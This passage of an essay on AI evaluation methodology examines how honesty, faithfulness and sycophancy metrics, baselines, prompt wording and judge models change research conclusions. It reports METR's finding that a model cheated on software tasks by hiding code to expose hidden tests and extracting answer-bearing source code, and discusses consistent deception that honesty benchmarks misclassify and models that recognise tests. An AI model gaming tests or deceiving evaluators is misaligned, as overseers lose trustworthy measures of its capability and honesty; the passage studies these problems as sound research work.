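Ren and colleagues ran 30 models on about 1,500 examples. Among the ten models they list, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. They then ranked 27 models by training compute. That ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. An evaluator who measured honesty by accuracy would have concluded that models trained with more compute are more honest, while one who used MASK would have concluded the opposite. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for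 current systems, but the two metrics would still measure different things.

MASK's metric itself depends on research decisions, such as how to score evasion. Ren and colleagues score honesty as 1 minus the share of lies, and they don't count an evasive reply as a lie. Suppose that, on 100 examples, model X tells the truth on 40, evades on 30 and lies on 30, while model Y tells the truth on 60 and lies on 40. X scores higher on honesty, 70% to 60%, although Y tells the truth more often. Whether evasion under pressure is honest depends on the case. Declining to quote a figure in a press statement might be admirable, but dodging an auditor's question usually isn't.

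The benchmark also doesn't measure lies of omission, and it has no separate test for the intent to mislead that its scenarios imply. The definition of belief matters most. Ren and colleagues treat the answers a model gives consistently without pressure as its belief. If a model gave the same false answer to the neutral questions as to the loaded one, MASK would classify it as honest but badly informed. It would therefore misclassify deliberate, consistent deception, the kind that alignment researchers fear most.

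### Whether a model's reasoning is faithful

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers would like to use it to find out what led to an answer, but this only works if the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer.

Young tested how much the measured faithfulness of 12 models depends on the classifier used. Each question came with a hint, such as an opinion attributed to a professor, that pointed to a wrong answer. Young collected 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer, and had three classifiers judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. A program that searched for 38 text patterns classed 74.4% of the cases as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to examine whatever the program missed raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet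 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, classed 69.7% as faithful.

For sycophancy hints, the program with the panel gave 97.3% and Sonnet gave 53.9%. Out of 2,034 cases, the panel version accepted 883 that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted only 2 that the panel version rejected. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.06. The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the panel and seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third.

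A model that writes "the professor suggests B" and then gives a seemingly independent argument for B has mentioned the hint without admitting that it relied on it. Pattern matching counts the mention, whereas the Sonnet classifier checked for reliance. A mention may be enough for an overseer who only wants to know what information reached the model, but not for one who wants to know why it answered B. Young does not claim that any of the classifiers is right, and recommends that researchers report the range of results across them.

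Some disagreements between metrics are simpler than this one. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated SycEval on 400 mathematical and medical questions and had two models grade the same answers. GPT-4o flagged 93 of the 400 as sycophantic and Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40, with only 29 in common. Those questions have reference answers, so at least one grader made mistakes, and a better grader would narrow the gap. That would not settle whether the professor example is faithful, because someone first has to decide what faithfulness requires.

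### Combining several scores into one

Even when everyone accepts the benchmarks, someone has to decide how to combine them. Suppose a team tests two methods on three sycophancy benchmarks and, like Chen and colleagues, scores each method by the share of the gap it closes.

| | Correcting false claims | Resisting stated opinions | Avoiding flattery | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
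| Method A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Method B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A wins on the arithmetic mean and B wins on the geometric mean. The two formulas define sycophancy differently. With an arithmetic mean, a large gain on facts can make up for no gain on flattery, as if the three benchmarks measured interchangeable amounts of one thing. With a geometric mean, the zero on flattery makes the overall score zero, despite the gains on the other two benchmarks. A is probably the better method for a medical reference tool, since its users need correct answers more than candid feedback on their writing. Someone building a chatbot for people who share their creative work might well choose B.

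The geometric mean, which Chen and colleagues chose, also has drawbacks. If A closed just 0.1 of the gap on flattery, its geometric mean would be 0.43 and it would beat B on both formulas. A overtakes B at about 0.08. If the flattery benchmark has 100 items and the original model passes 50, 0.08 of the gap is four items. The number a model passes on 100 fresh items would typically vary by about five by chance, which could decide which method wins. The geometric mean also has no sensible value when a method worsens the score on one benchmark, so researchers then need another rule, such as counting every loss as zero.

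### Eleven hours or 270

The targets of capability research are not always easy to measure, though Bowkis and colleagues describe them as generally so. In June, METR (2026) reported on an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. During the software tasks, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

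METR's standard rule counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave an estimated time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the attempts as successes, the estimate rose beyond 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. When it discarded the attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Discarding them also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model.

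Counting cheats as failures measures what Sol achieves within the rules of the task, so it may understate what Sol could do if it had no shortcut. Counting them as successes measures how often Sol gets the required output by any means, which overstates its skill at the task. Discarding them measures its performance on the attempts where it did not cheat, which may not be typical. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It also noted that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

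METR still had to reach a conclusion about risk, and it judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, and so would not make fully automated AI research possible. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities, which is weak evidence against a sudden jump. But METR only needed an upper limit, and several rough indicators together can support "not far beyond current models" even when they cannot support a particular number of hours.

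### Whether several imperfect metrics are enough

METR's reasoning is an example of a more general reply to all these difficulties, which is that no single metric has to be valid if several imperfect ones agree. Suppose three sycophancy tests each have an 80% chance of being right about whether M helps. If their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all three use the same faulty judge and the errors come from that judge, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, and three matching results will look more convincing than they should.

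Yang and colleagues' results offer the reply some support. The researchers asked whether sycophancy mainly arises in the late stage of training, where models learn from human preferences. Their three benchmarks gave opposite results for the overall effect of training, but all three suggest that the answer to this question is no. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the score before the late stage was already at least 85% of the final score. Because this finding holds across three very different ways of measuring sycophancy, it is unlikely to be a product of any one of them.

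A second metric can also reveal a problem that the first one misses. When Pulipaka and colleagues told eight models to prioritise accuracy, the rate of sycophantic conversations fell for all of them, from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Gemini's rate of failing to acknowledge what the user had shared, which was measured separately, rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. The sycophancy score alone would have made the instruction look like a clear success, and an average of the two scores would have hidden most of the tradeoff.

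Using several metrics does not help when they all fail on the same cases. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared automatic measures of faithfulness with human annotations, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the model's final answer was correct, the purpose-built metrics scored between 0.63 and 0.67. When it was wrong, none was detectably better than chance, and those cases contained 69% of the unfaithful reasoning. A language model acting as judge, which worked differently from the metrics, still scored 0.68 on them.

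A metric can show a clear difference between two models and still rank them in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports tests of several new metrics on two models whose order on faithfulness was already known from a separate criterion. Every metric showed a statistically significant difference between the models, but one put them in the wrong order. Without the separate criterion, nobody could have known which metric to distrust. For social sycophancy, human ratings could serve as that criterion. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) built a measure using psychometrics, the methods psychologists use to check that a questionnaire captures what it should.

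Optimisation weakens the reply further. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports experiments with six faithfulness metrics on three models. Training a model to score better on one contextual metric, which tests how the answer depends on the reasoning text, did not always improve the others. Metrics left out of training can therefore show that a gain is narrow, but only until someone adds them to the training target. For this reason, Pulipaka and colleagues released their benchmark for evaluation only, and warned that a model trained against their judge would learn to satisfy the judge's reading of ten rules.

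All of this assumes that people write the metrics and can see their faults. Bowkis and colleagues observe that human researchers currently write the metrics, such as the "performance gap recovered" score in Anthropic's experiments, and agents optimise against them. They expect that agents will write metrics too, and that the flaws in those metrics will be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people don't anticipate, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

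This is a forecast, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors in current AI-written research are fairly easy to catch. But their point about how the damage spreads does not depend on the forecast, because a flaw in a metric affects all the work that optimises against it, whoever wrote the metric. If the manager's agent writes a sycophancy test that treats any sign of warmth as a fault, the team will keep the methods that make the model colder.

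## Baselines and what counts as an improvement

Even with a valid sycophancy metric, the manager cannot judge whether method M is an improvement without knowing what baseline the researcher compared it with and how well she set that baseline up. Suppose again that the original model gives way on 30% of the test questions and the model trained with M on 22%. The researcher then adds one line to the original model's prompt, telling it to correct users who are wrong, and it gives way on 21%. M still beats the original model without that line, but adding the line works slightly better and requires no training.

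*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes three comparisons that a new method needs. An ablation removes one component to find out whether it helps. A simple baseline tests whether a much simpler method does as well. A state-of-the-art comparison compares the method with the best existing ones of similar complexity. The one-line instruction is a simple baseline, and M could do well in the other two comparisons even if nobody had tried the instruction.

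### How baselines end up weak

Researchers can pick a bad baseline without meaning to. They may compare with an old method because earlier papers did, or run a competing method with its default settings, even though the best settings differ from task to task. These settings, called hyperparameters, include the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more, because they are still developing it and know which settings matter. They may give the baseline less computing time than the new method, or leave out an alternative that needs little computation.

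Weak baselines are common in graph machine learning, which makes predictions about networks such as molecules. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) compares the baseline scores in published papers with scores that other papers had already reported for the same methods. In 67.1% of the analysed papers, at least one baseline score was significantly worse than one already reported. The share of papers can be this high even if most baselines are sound. If one score in ten were weak, about 65% of papers with ten baselines would contain at least one weak score. On the worst dataset, 29.6% of individual scores fell below those already reported. The rates were lower for a group of benchmarks with a manually maintained leaderboard, which suggests that some researchers hadn't found the better score.

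Two methods can also be given the same budget but use different amounts. In *Winning by Peeking* (2026), the researchers gave the same time limit to their own AutoML system, which chooses and tunes models automatically, and to two others. The other two treated it as a hard limit, but the researchers' system used it only to decide whether to start another round, so it could run over. The researchers recommend reporting the time each system actually took.

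Sometimes researchers can't equalise the budgets. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which presents an AI system for scientific research, tried to give every rival system the same number of experiments, but one rival, Kosmos, ran only through a website that offered no way to control that number. The paper discloses the problem, but a reader still cannot tell whether it helped or hurt Kosmos.

### What unequal tuning does to a comparison

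Unequal tuning creates a gap even between two equally good methods. If a researcher tries 100 configurations of M and ten of its rival, she should expect M's best score to lead by about one standard deviation of a single configuration's score, through luck alone. That is about 3 points if every configuration has a true success rate of 70% and she scores each one on a separate set of 200 questions. If she runs the rival only once, at its default settings, the expected lead is about 8 points, as large as the whole effect M seemed to have.

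This gap is only luck, so she could remove it by testing both winners on new questions. But configurations usually differ in real quality too. Suppose the true success rates of each method's configurations also vary around 70%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. M's expected lead then grows to about 4.4 points, and half of it remains on new questions. M's best configuration really is better than the best one she found for the rival, but only because she tried ten times as many configurations of M. With 100 configurations each, the two methods would tie on average. A held-out test, which uses data kept out of the search, can't correct for a poorly tuned baseline.

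### What happened when researchers went back and checked

In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error, Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly, as if they came from different algorithms. Different published implementations of the same algorithm also gave very different scores, so a researcher could make a baseline strong or weak by choosing which one to use.

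Lucic and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. They ran a large search over settings for several variants and found that most could reach similar scores and none consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) also used automatic tuning, on language models. They found that a standard LSTM, a design from the 1990s, outperformed newer architectures once they had tuned the techniques that stop it memorising its training text.

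Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce 18 neural recommendation systems from leading conferences and could do so with reasonable effort for only seven. Ellington and colleagues note that simpler methods could often outperform six of those seven. In McGreivy and Hakim's (2024) review of machine learning for solving the equations of fluid flow, 60 of the 76 articles (79%) that claimed to beat a standard numerical method had used a weak baseline. They asked researchers to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, against a numerical method that is efficient for the problem.

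People tend to audit fields they already suspect, so these proportions may not hold for machine learning in general. But the problem has continued. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models that predict how cells respond to changes in their genes, and none outperformed the simple baselines.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Alignment researchers have had a similar dispute over sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite a language model's internal signals as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features seem to match something a person can name, such as mentions of living rooms, so researchers hoped to use them to inspect and control models.

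*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features help with probing, which means training a small classifier on a model's internal signals to detect a property of the text. It compared probes built on these features with ordinary methods such as logistic regression on 113 datasets. The main test imitated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that scores best on validation data, and then uses it on test data. Adding the autoencoder probes to the available methods slightly lowered the test score when training data were plentiful, and gave no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or one class was rare.

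The researchers nearly reached a conclusion more favourable to autoencoder probes. Their first probes read only the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each text. When they let the autoencoder probes read the whole text, these probes beat the baseline far more often, until the researchers let the baseline read the whole text too.

| Autoencoder probe | Baseline | Share of datasets where the autoencoder probe wins |
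|---|---|---|
| Reads the last token | Reads the last token | 2.2% |
| Reads the whole text | Reads the last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two on validation data | Better of last-token and whole-text versions on validation data | 8.7% |

A team that had improved only its own probes could have reported a ninefold rise in the win rate. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that a weak baseline also explains an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who found that autoencoder probes did slightly better on a single dataset. They acknowledge that more work on the autoencoder probes might reverse their finding, and ask researchers to put equal effort into both sides of a comparison.

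*AxBench* (2025) tests steering, which means making a model bring a chosen concept, such as baseball, into its replies. Prompting the model worked much better than using sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen argued that this comparison had understated how well the autoencoders could perform. Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to select features and match them to concepts. They also set the steering strength for each feature separately, whereas the original comparison had used one strength for all of them. The autoencoders then came close to the benchmark's published score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still trailed prompting. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) supports part of their argument. It found that better feature selection raised the average steering score of one model's autoencoders from 0.171 to 0.399.

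Jørgensen and Hansen's own comparison gave the autoencoders an advantage, though. They tried 20 strengths for each feature and kept the 50 best matches between features and concepts, but they treated prompting as having nothing to tune, although the wording of a prompt is also a choice.

Prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train language models to follow instructions. Whether it is unfair depends on the claim. A company that wants to steer its product can use a prompt, so a new steering method has to beat prompting. A researcher who wants to know whether an autoencoder's features capture real concepts may learn more from a comparison with other methods that act on internal signals. Comparing only with other autoencoders can be misleading too. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a type of autoencoder that clearly beat earlier ones on a standard benchmark, but only marginally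 on a collection of 113 datasets.

### Baselines for AI research agents

Benchmark designers often choose the baselines for AI research agents' experiments. *FML-bench* (2026) builds each of its 18 tasks on a recognised baseline. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) surveys earlier experiments, including benchmarks that score agents by their improvement over a supplied baseline. Such tests provide little evidence about which baseline an agent would choose itself, or how thoroughly the agent would tune it. *AgentExpt* (2025) describes an agent that recommends baselines based on what related papers used. That would save researchers time, but it could also pass on any weak baseline that a field is used to.

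*Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested whether weak baselines explained its agents' success. The agents had to improve on 20 published models, ten of which the original researchers had already tuned. In a separate run, the same agent, with the same budget but allowed to change only the hyperparameters, recovered a small fraction of the gain. On one benchmark, the improvement was 4.3 on the study's scale with tuning alone and 46.4 when the agent could also replace the underlying network. Poor tuning of the original models therefore can't explain most of that gain.

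### People as the baseline

Anthropic's two 2026 studies also used human researchers as a baseline for the agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gives the technical account of the experiment with nine copies of Claude, in which the task was to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it matches a strong model trained on correct labels. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work.

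If the two people worked eight hours a day, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. The agents could submit unlimited answers for scoring, which Wen and colleagues admit in effect turned the test set into a validation set. The agents did find methods that scored much higher than four tuned older ones on this dataset. The top method also worked on two other datasets, though another of the leading methods gave no improvement beyond noise in Anthropic's production training. But to show that agents "outperform human researchers", as the summary claims, Anthropic would have to ask people to invent methods with similar time and access to scores.

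Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers to propose new methods. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults under study. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. They submitted written designs and could not revise them after seeing a score. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults.

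Being unable to revise matters a great deal under this scoring rule, which gives zero to a method that leaves any benchmark unimproved or damages the model's general ability. For three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the ability check scored above zero. A researcher who saw a zero could look for the cause and try again, as the agents did. The agents needed those attempts too, since a team of five searched for an average of 6.4 hours before it beat the best human idea.

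The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods. If a fault had four human ideas and 150 agent methods, all equally good and equally noisy, the best agent method would score about 1.6 standard deviations above the best human idea, on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that their participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, since those at leading AI companies may have more time, resources and incentive.

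Cost is a better argument for the agents. At the rates Chen and colleagues give, five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960 in model charges, while a single human idea cost up to $1,200. Neither figure includes the computing time for training or the work of building the benchmarks. Still, based on this study, the agents are probably the better purchase for a company with benchmarks and a thousand dollars.

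In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose the starting point in 30 others. The two groups reached similar scores. Agents in both groups could revise their starting idea, and those given a human idea could abandon it. The person who had proposed the human idea took no further part, so the result concerns only the value of a written starting idea. A researcher who advised the agents throughout might have made more difference.

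### Whether fair baselines cost too much

A common reply to these criticisms is that tuning every baseline as thoroughly as a new method takes too much compute. A paper with ten baselines and 100 configurations of each would need 1,000 training runs before the researchers tested their own idea.

A fair comparison needs equal tuning budgets, but they can be small. The researcher who tried 100 configurations of M and ten of its rival could have tried 30 of each, for a total of 60 runs instead of 110. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes 30 configurations as in line with typical practice. Small budgets favour methods that work well with little tuning, so researchers should state the budget, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends.

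With many baselines, even 30 configurations each may be too many. *SORA* (2026), which trains image classifiers to resist deliberately altered inputs, used one fixed setting for its own method on every dataset, but used adjusted or previously published settings for the baselines where these existed. Any advantage from tuning should then mostly go to the baselines, which makes a win for the new method more convincing. This doesn't work for a new method that needs careful tuning.

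AI systems also make strong baselines cheaper to build. Ellington and colleagues took 36 prediction tasks from articles in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each presenting a deep-learning method. In each attempt, Claude Opus 5 wrote one script that could run for up to 30 minutes on ordinary processors, without pretrained models. They measured how much of the published gain the script recovered:

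(script's score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score).

The trivial score comes from a rule such as always guessing the most common answer. If that rule scores 0.50 and the published model 0.90, a script that scores 0.88 recovers 95% of the gain. The median across the 36 tasks was 95.5%. The typical script matched or beat the published model on 12 tasks and recovered less than half of the gain on six.

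These baselines weren't always simple, since 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used PyTorch, a neural network library. For most tasks, the agent could also read the published score in the documentation, and the team compared the agent's scores with published ones instead of rerunning the original models. But a reviewer can now get a useful answer on whether a simpler method comes close with half an hour of computing, at least for prediction tasks with known answers.

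Even when baselines take little work to build, it still matters who decides how much effort goes into them. If the manager asks one agent to develop M and build the baseline, and judges the agent by the margin between the two, it can raise the margin by improving M or by neglecting the baseline. He could instead give the baseline to a second agent, with the same budget and an instruction to beat M.

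## Prompt wording, datasets and judge models

Even if two agents with equal budgets develop M and its baseline, the comparison still depends on how both are evaluated. Someone has to write the prompts, pick the questions and choose the judge model that grades the replies. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the 8 points that separate M from the original model.

### How much wording alone moves a score

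In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported that subtle changes in prompt format could change the accuracy of the model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, this sensitivity remained in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt shifted results by 30 points.

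More recent models are still sensitive to prompt wording. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 1,500 benchmark problems about 20 ways each, and discarded any version that a second model judged to have a different answer. Phi-4, one of the eight open models they tested, solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems in their original wording. It solved 38.2% of them in every wording and 99.2% in at least one. Across all models and benchmarks, the average gap between these last two percentages was 74.7 percentage points.

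That gap is much larger than the effect of a typical rewording. If a model had an independent 95% chance of answering each of 20 rewordings correctly, it would get all 20 right on 36% of problems. Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lost more correct answers than they gained, although a model that starts at 93% has little room to gain. They did not compare the automated checks with human judgement, so some of the lost answers may come from rewordings that changed the problem.

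Some tests are much more stable. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish-language benchmarks, includes five versions of each prompt. Their scores were close together on many tasks and widely spread on others. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports a similar range, with format having almost no effect in some cases and dominating the average score in others. A researcher therefore has to measure how sensitive her own test is.

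### The prompt as part of the behaviour

In a sycophancy test, the user's message is the pressure the model should resist. A more insistent message makes the test harder, and no level of insistence is neutral. In a mathematics test, wording is a nuisance because the right answer stays the same however the question is worded.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open models 42,608 factual questions and added the user's opinion in 21 different ways. When the opinion was wrong, the wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" reduced accuracy the most, by 29 points to 28%. Attributing the answer to an unnamed expert had the next largest effect, a drop of 16 points. Whether users described themselves as experts changed accuracy by at most 2 points, but an opinion the user was "not very sure" of had the least influence.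 So "I teach this period and it's 1912" may influence a model little more than "I think it's 1912."

Benchmark developers can also vary the pressure by accident. SycEval includes objections made before and after the model answers. On mathematics questions, its developers found more sycophancy with the early objections (61.75% against 56.52%) and attributed the difference to timing. But Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that at the two mildest levels of pressure, the early objection named a specific answer, while the late one only told the model that it was wrong.

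Gupta and colleagues wrote the missing version, a late objection that names an answer, and ran five tests on three small open models. Naming an answer made the models follow the user 14 to 49 percentage points more often. When both the early and late objections named an answer, the models caved less to the early one in three of the five tests, the reverse of the published result. Gupta and colleagues did not test the commercial models used in SycEval, so their results don't show how much of the original gap between early and late objections came from timing.

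The instructions around a question also affect the results. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, gave four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, medical questions, many of which lacked important information. An automated judge counted how often the models gave an overconfident answer that could be unsafe. Among three prompts that asked for replies under the same four headings, the rate of such answers was 22.9% with an instruction to hold back when information was insufficient, 37.7% with no such instruction, and 79.8% with an instruction to commit to a definite answer. The rate therefore depended on the prompt as well as the model. A hospital can test the prompt it will use, but a researcher who wants to know a model's general tendency has to decide which prompts are representative.

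A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test than it would with a real user, as with the file named "scheming_test.py". SycEval's objections end with a demand for a "CONCISE response!!!", which few people would write. The model might correct the user because the exchange looks like a quiz, or play along because it looks like a game. Lifelike details, such as a deadline or an anxious user, might reduce this problem, but each one also adds pressure. *SyPS* (2026) describes a person asking whether they are wrong to want payment for emotional labour. The model said they were wrong when the question was framed neutrally, but said they were not wrong when they sounded as if they wanted validation.

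### Which examples count

Seo and colleagues started with 101,033 questions and removed unsuitable ones, such as those that depended on an article the model would not see. They then kept only the questions that four language models had assigned to the same topic. This rule was unrelated to sycophancy, but it removed more than half of the remaining questions. Users' opinions swayed the models more on biographies, arts and sports than on other topics, so a rule that left a different mix of topics could have changed the average effect.

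Researchers often drop questions that a model can't answer correctly even without pressure, because it has no correct answer to abandon. If they are comparing two models, they may keep only the questions that both get right. Both choices are defensible, but they can give different results. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about reply format from the objection to the original question. This raised one model's caving by 14.3 points on the 42 questions it had answered correctly, and by 19.0 points on the 36 that a second model had also answered correctly.

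The mix of cases in a test can determine how large an improvement looks. Afrasyab's instruction to hold back reduced unsafe answers by 31.3 points on one set of questions and by 16.9 on another. For diagnostic cases with complete information, the reduction was 6.7 points and could have been due to chance. A test made up mostly of incomplete cases would therefore make the instruction look much more effective than a test made up mostly of complete ones.

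Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If the conversations used to train M came from the same trivia collection as the test, M may stick to its answers because it has memorised them. Its score would then overstate how well it does on other questions. The baseline can be contaminated too, since developers train models on large parts of the public internet, and two of the three collections that Seo and colleagues used date from 2017. The researcher can write new questions, but then she can't compare her results with published scores.

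### Judges and their thresholds

Researchers increasingly have a language model grade the replies. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' replies to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same replies using 12 versions of the grading instructions, all with the same definition of harm. For DeepSeek V3, the share of replies graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Small changes in phrasing moved it by up to 20.1 percentage points, even when the structure of the instructions stayed the same.

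The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under nearly every version of the instructions, but models in the middle often swapped places. Results for copyright requests varied the most, by 39.6 points, while no replies to harassment requests were judged harmful under any version. This suggests that wording matters most where people could reasonably disagree about what is harmful. Zhang had no human grades, so the results can't show which instructions were right.

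Afrasyab used two judge models to grade the same answers by the same rules. According to the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, the instruction to hold back reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points. According to Claude Sonnet 5, the reduction was 13.1 points. Three doctors then graded samples of the answers without seeing either judge's verdicts. GPT-5.4-nano had flagged every answer they considered unsafe, but also 45% of those they considered safe. It was therefore useful for choosing answers for a doctor to review, but its percentages were too high to serve as estimates of the true rate of unsafe answers.

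A judge can also agree closely with people. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Cohen's kappa between a Claude judge and human raters was 0.86 on whether a reply complied with a harmful request in a useful way. That is a more concrete question than whether a polite reply gives in to the user.

### Three prompts and two judges

The following numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The researcher tests the original model and M on 200 history questions, words the user's mistaken opinion in three ways, and scores the replies with two judges. The lenient judge counts a reply as giving way only if it accepts the user's date. The strict judge also counts replies that fail to state the right date plainly, such as "You make a good point, though most sources give a different year." M learned from polite corrections, so it writes more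 replies of this kind than the original model.

| User's message | Lenient judge: original → M | Strict judge: original → M |
|---|---|---|
| "I think it's 1912, but I'm not sure." | 14% → 13% (p = 0.77) | 20% → 29% (p = 0.04) |
| "I'm very sure it's 1912." | 30% → 22% (p = 0.07) | 38% → 37% (p = 0.84) |
| "We think it's 1912." | 52% → 40% (p = 0.02) | 58% → 53% (p = 0.31) |

She would report that M significantly reduces sycophancy if she used the "we think" message and the lenient judge, and that M significantly increases it if she used the hesitant message and the strict judge. The other four combinations show no significant effect. She could defend all six combinations, and neither judge is faulty. The strict judge suits a teacher who worries that a student will leave with the wrong date, while the lenient judge suits someone who wants to know how often the model abandons the correct answer.

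### When a model's labels become the data

Social scientists have the same problem when they use language models to label texts for statistical analysis. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. All the texts already had reliable labels, mostly from people. Eighteen language models, up to GPT-4o and open models with about 70 billion parameters, relabelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

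The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with the original labels and again with each set of model labels, and used the term "LLM hacking" for cases where the model labels led to a different conclusion.

GPT-4o had the lowest overall error rate, 31%. Its labels showed a significant difference in 26.3% of cases where the original labels showed none. When the original labels did show a difference, its labels missed it 31.7% of the time and reversed it 4.3% of the time. Baumann and colleagues add these three rates and divide by two, so that hypotheses with and without a real difference count equally. The smallest models had an overall error rate of 50%, close to the 53% for labels assigned at random.

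A careful researcher could make these errors with a single reasonable prompt. Someone who searched all the combinations could find a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, and for 69.7% using only the seven best models.

Some of the errors are minor. If a p-value is 0.06 with the original labels and 0.04 with the model's, the conclusion counts as wrong although the evidence has hardly changed. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but Baumann and colleagues also found many far from it. Larger models made fewer errors, so newer ones may do better, but the gains were shrinking. In one family of models, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters reduced the error rate by only 5 percentage points.

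One result seems to contradict the evidence about wording, because prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that the researchers could explain. But they measured only whether the prompt included worked examples and detailed instructions, and their whole statistical model explained only 15% of the variation in errors. Writing a better prompt therefore does little to protect against errors, but the choice between two similar prompts can still change a conclusion.

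Human labels helped most. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% or more when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. With 1,000 human labels, the overall error rate fell to about 20%. Statistical corrections, which use a sample of human labels to adjust for the model's mistakes, could bring false positives down to about 5%, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Choosing the model that best matched the human sample reduced errors by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

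Baumann and colleagues distinguish LLM hacking from p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps the data and changes the analysis, for example by dropping outliers. In LLM hacking, the choice of model or prompt changes the data before the analysis begins, so a reviewer who reran the analysis on the published labels would get the same result and see nothing wrong. The two can occur together. The word "hacking" is slightly misleading because the term also covers honest mistakes made with one prompt, without trying others, and missed effects as well as false ones.

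### The same instructions, 480 times

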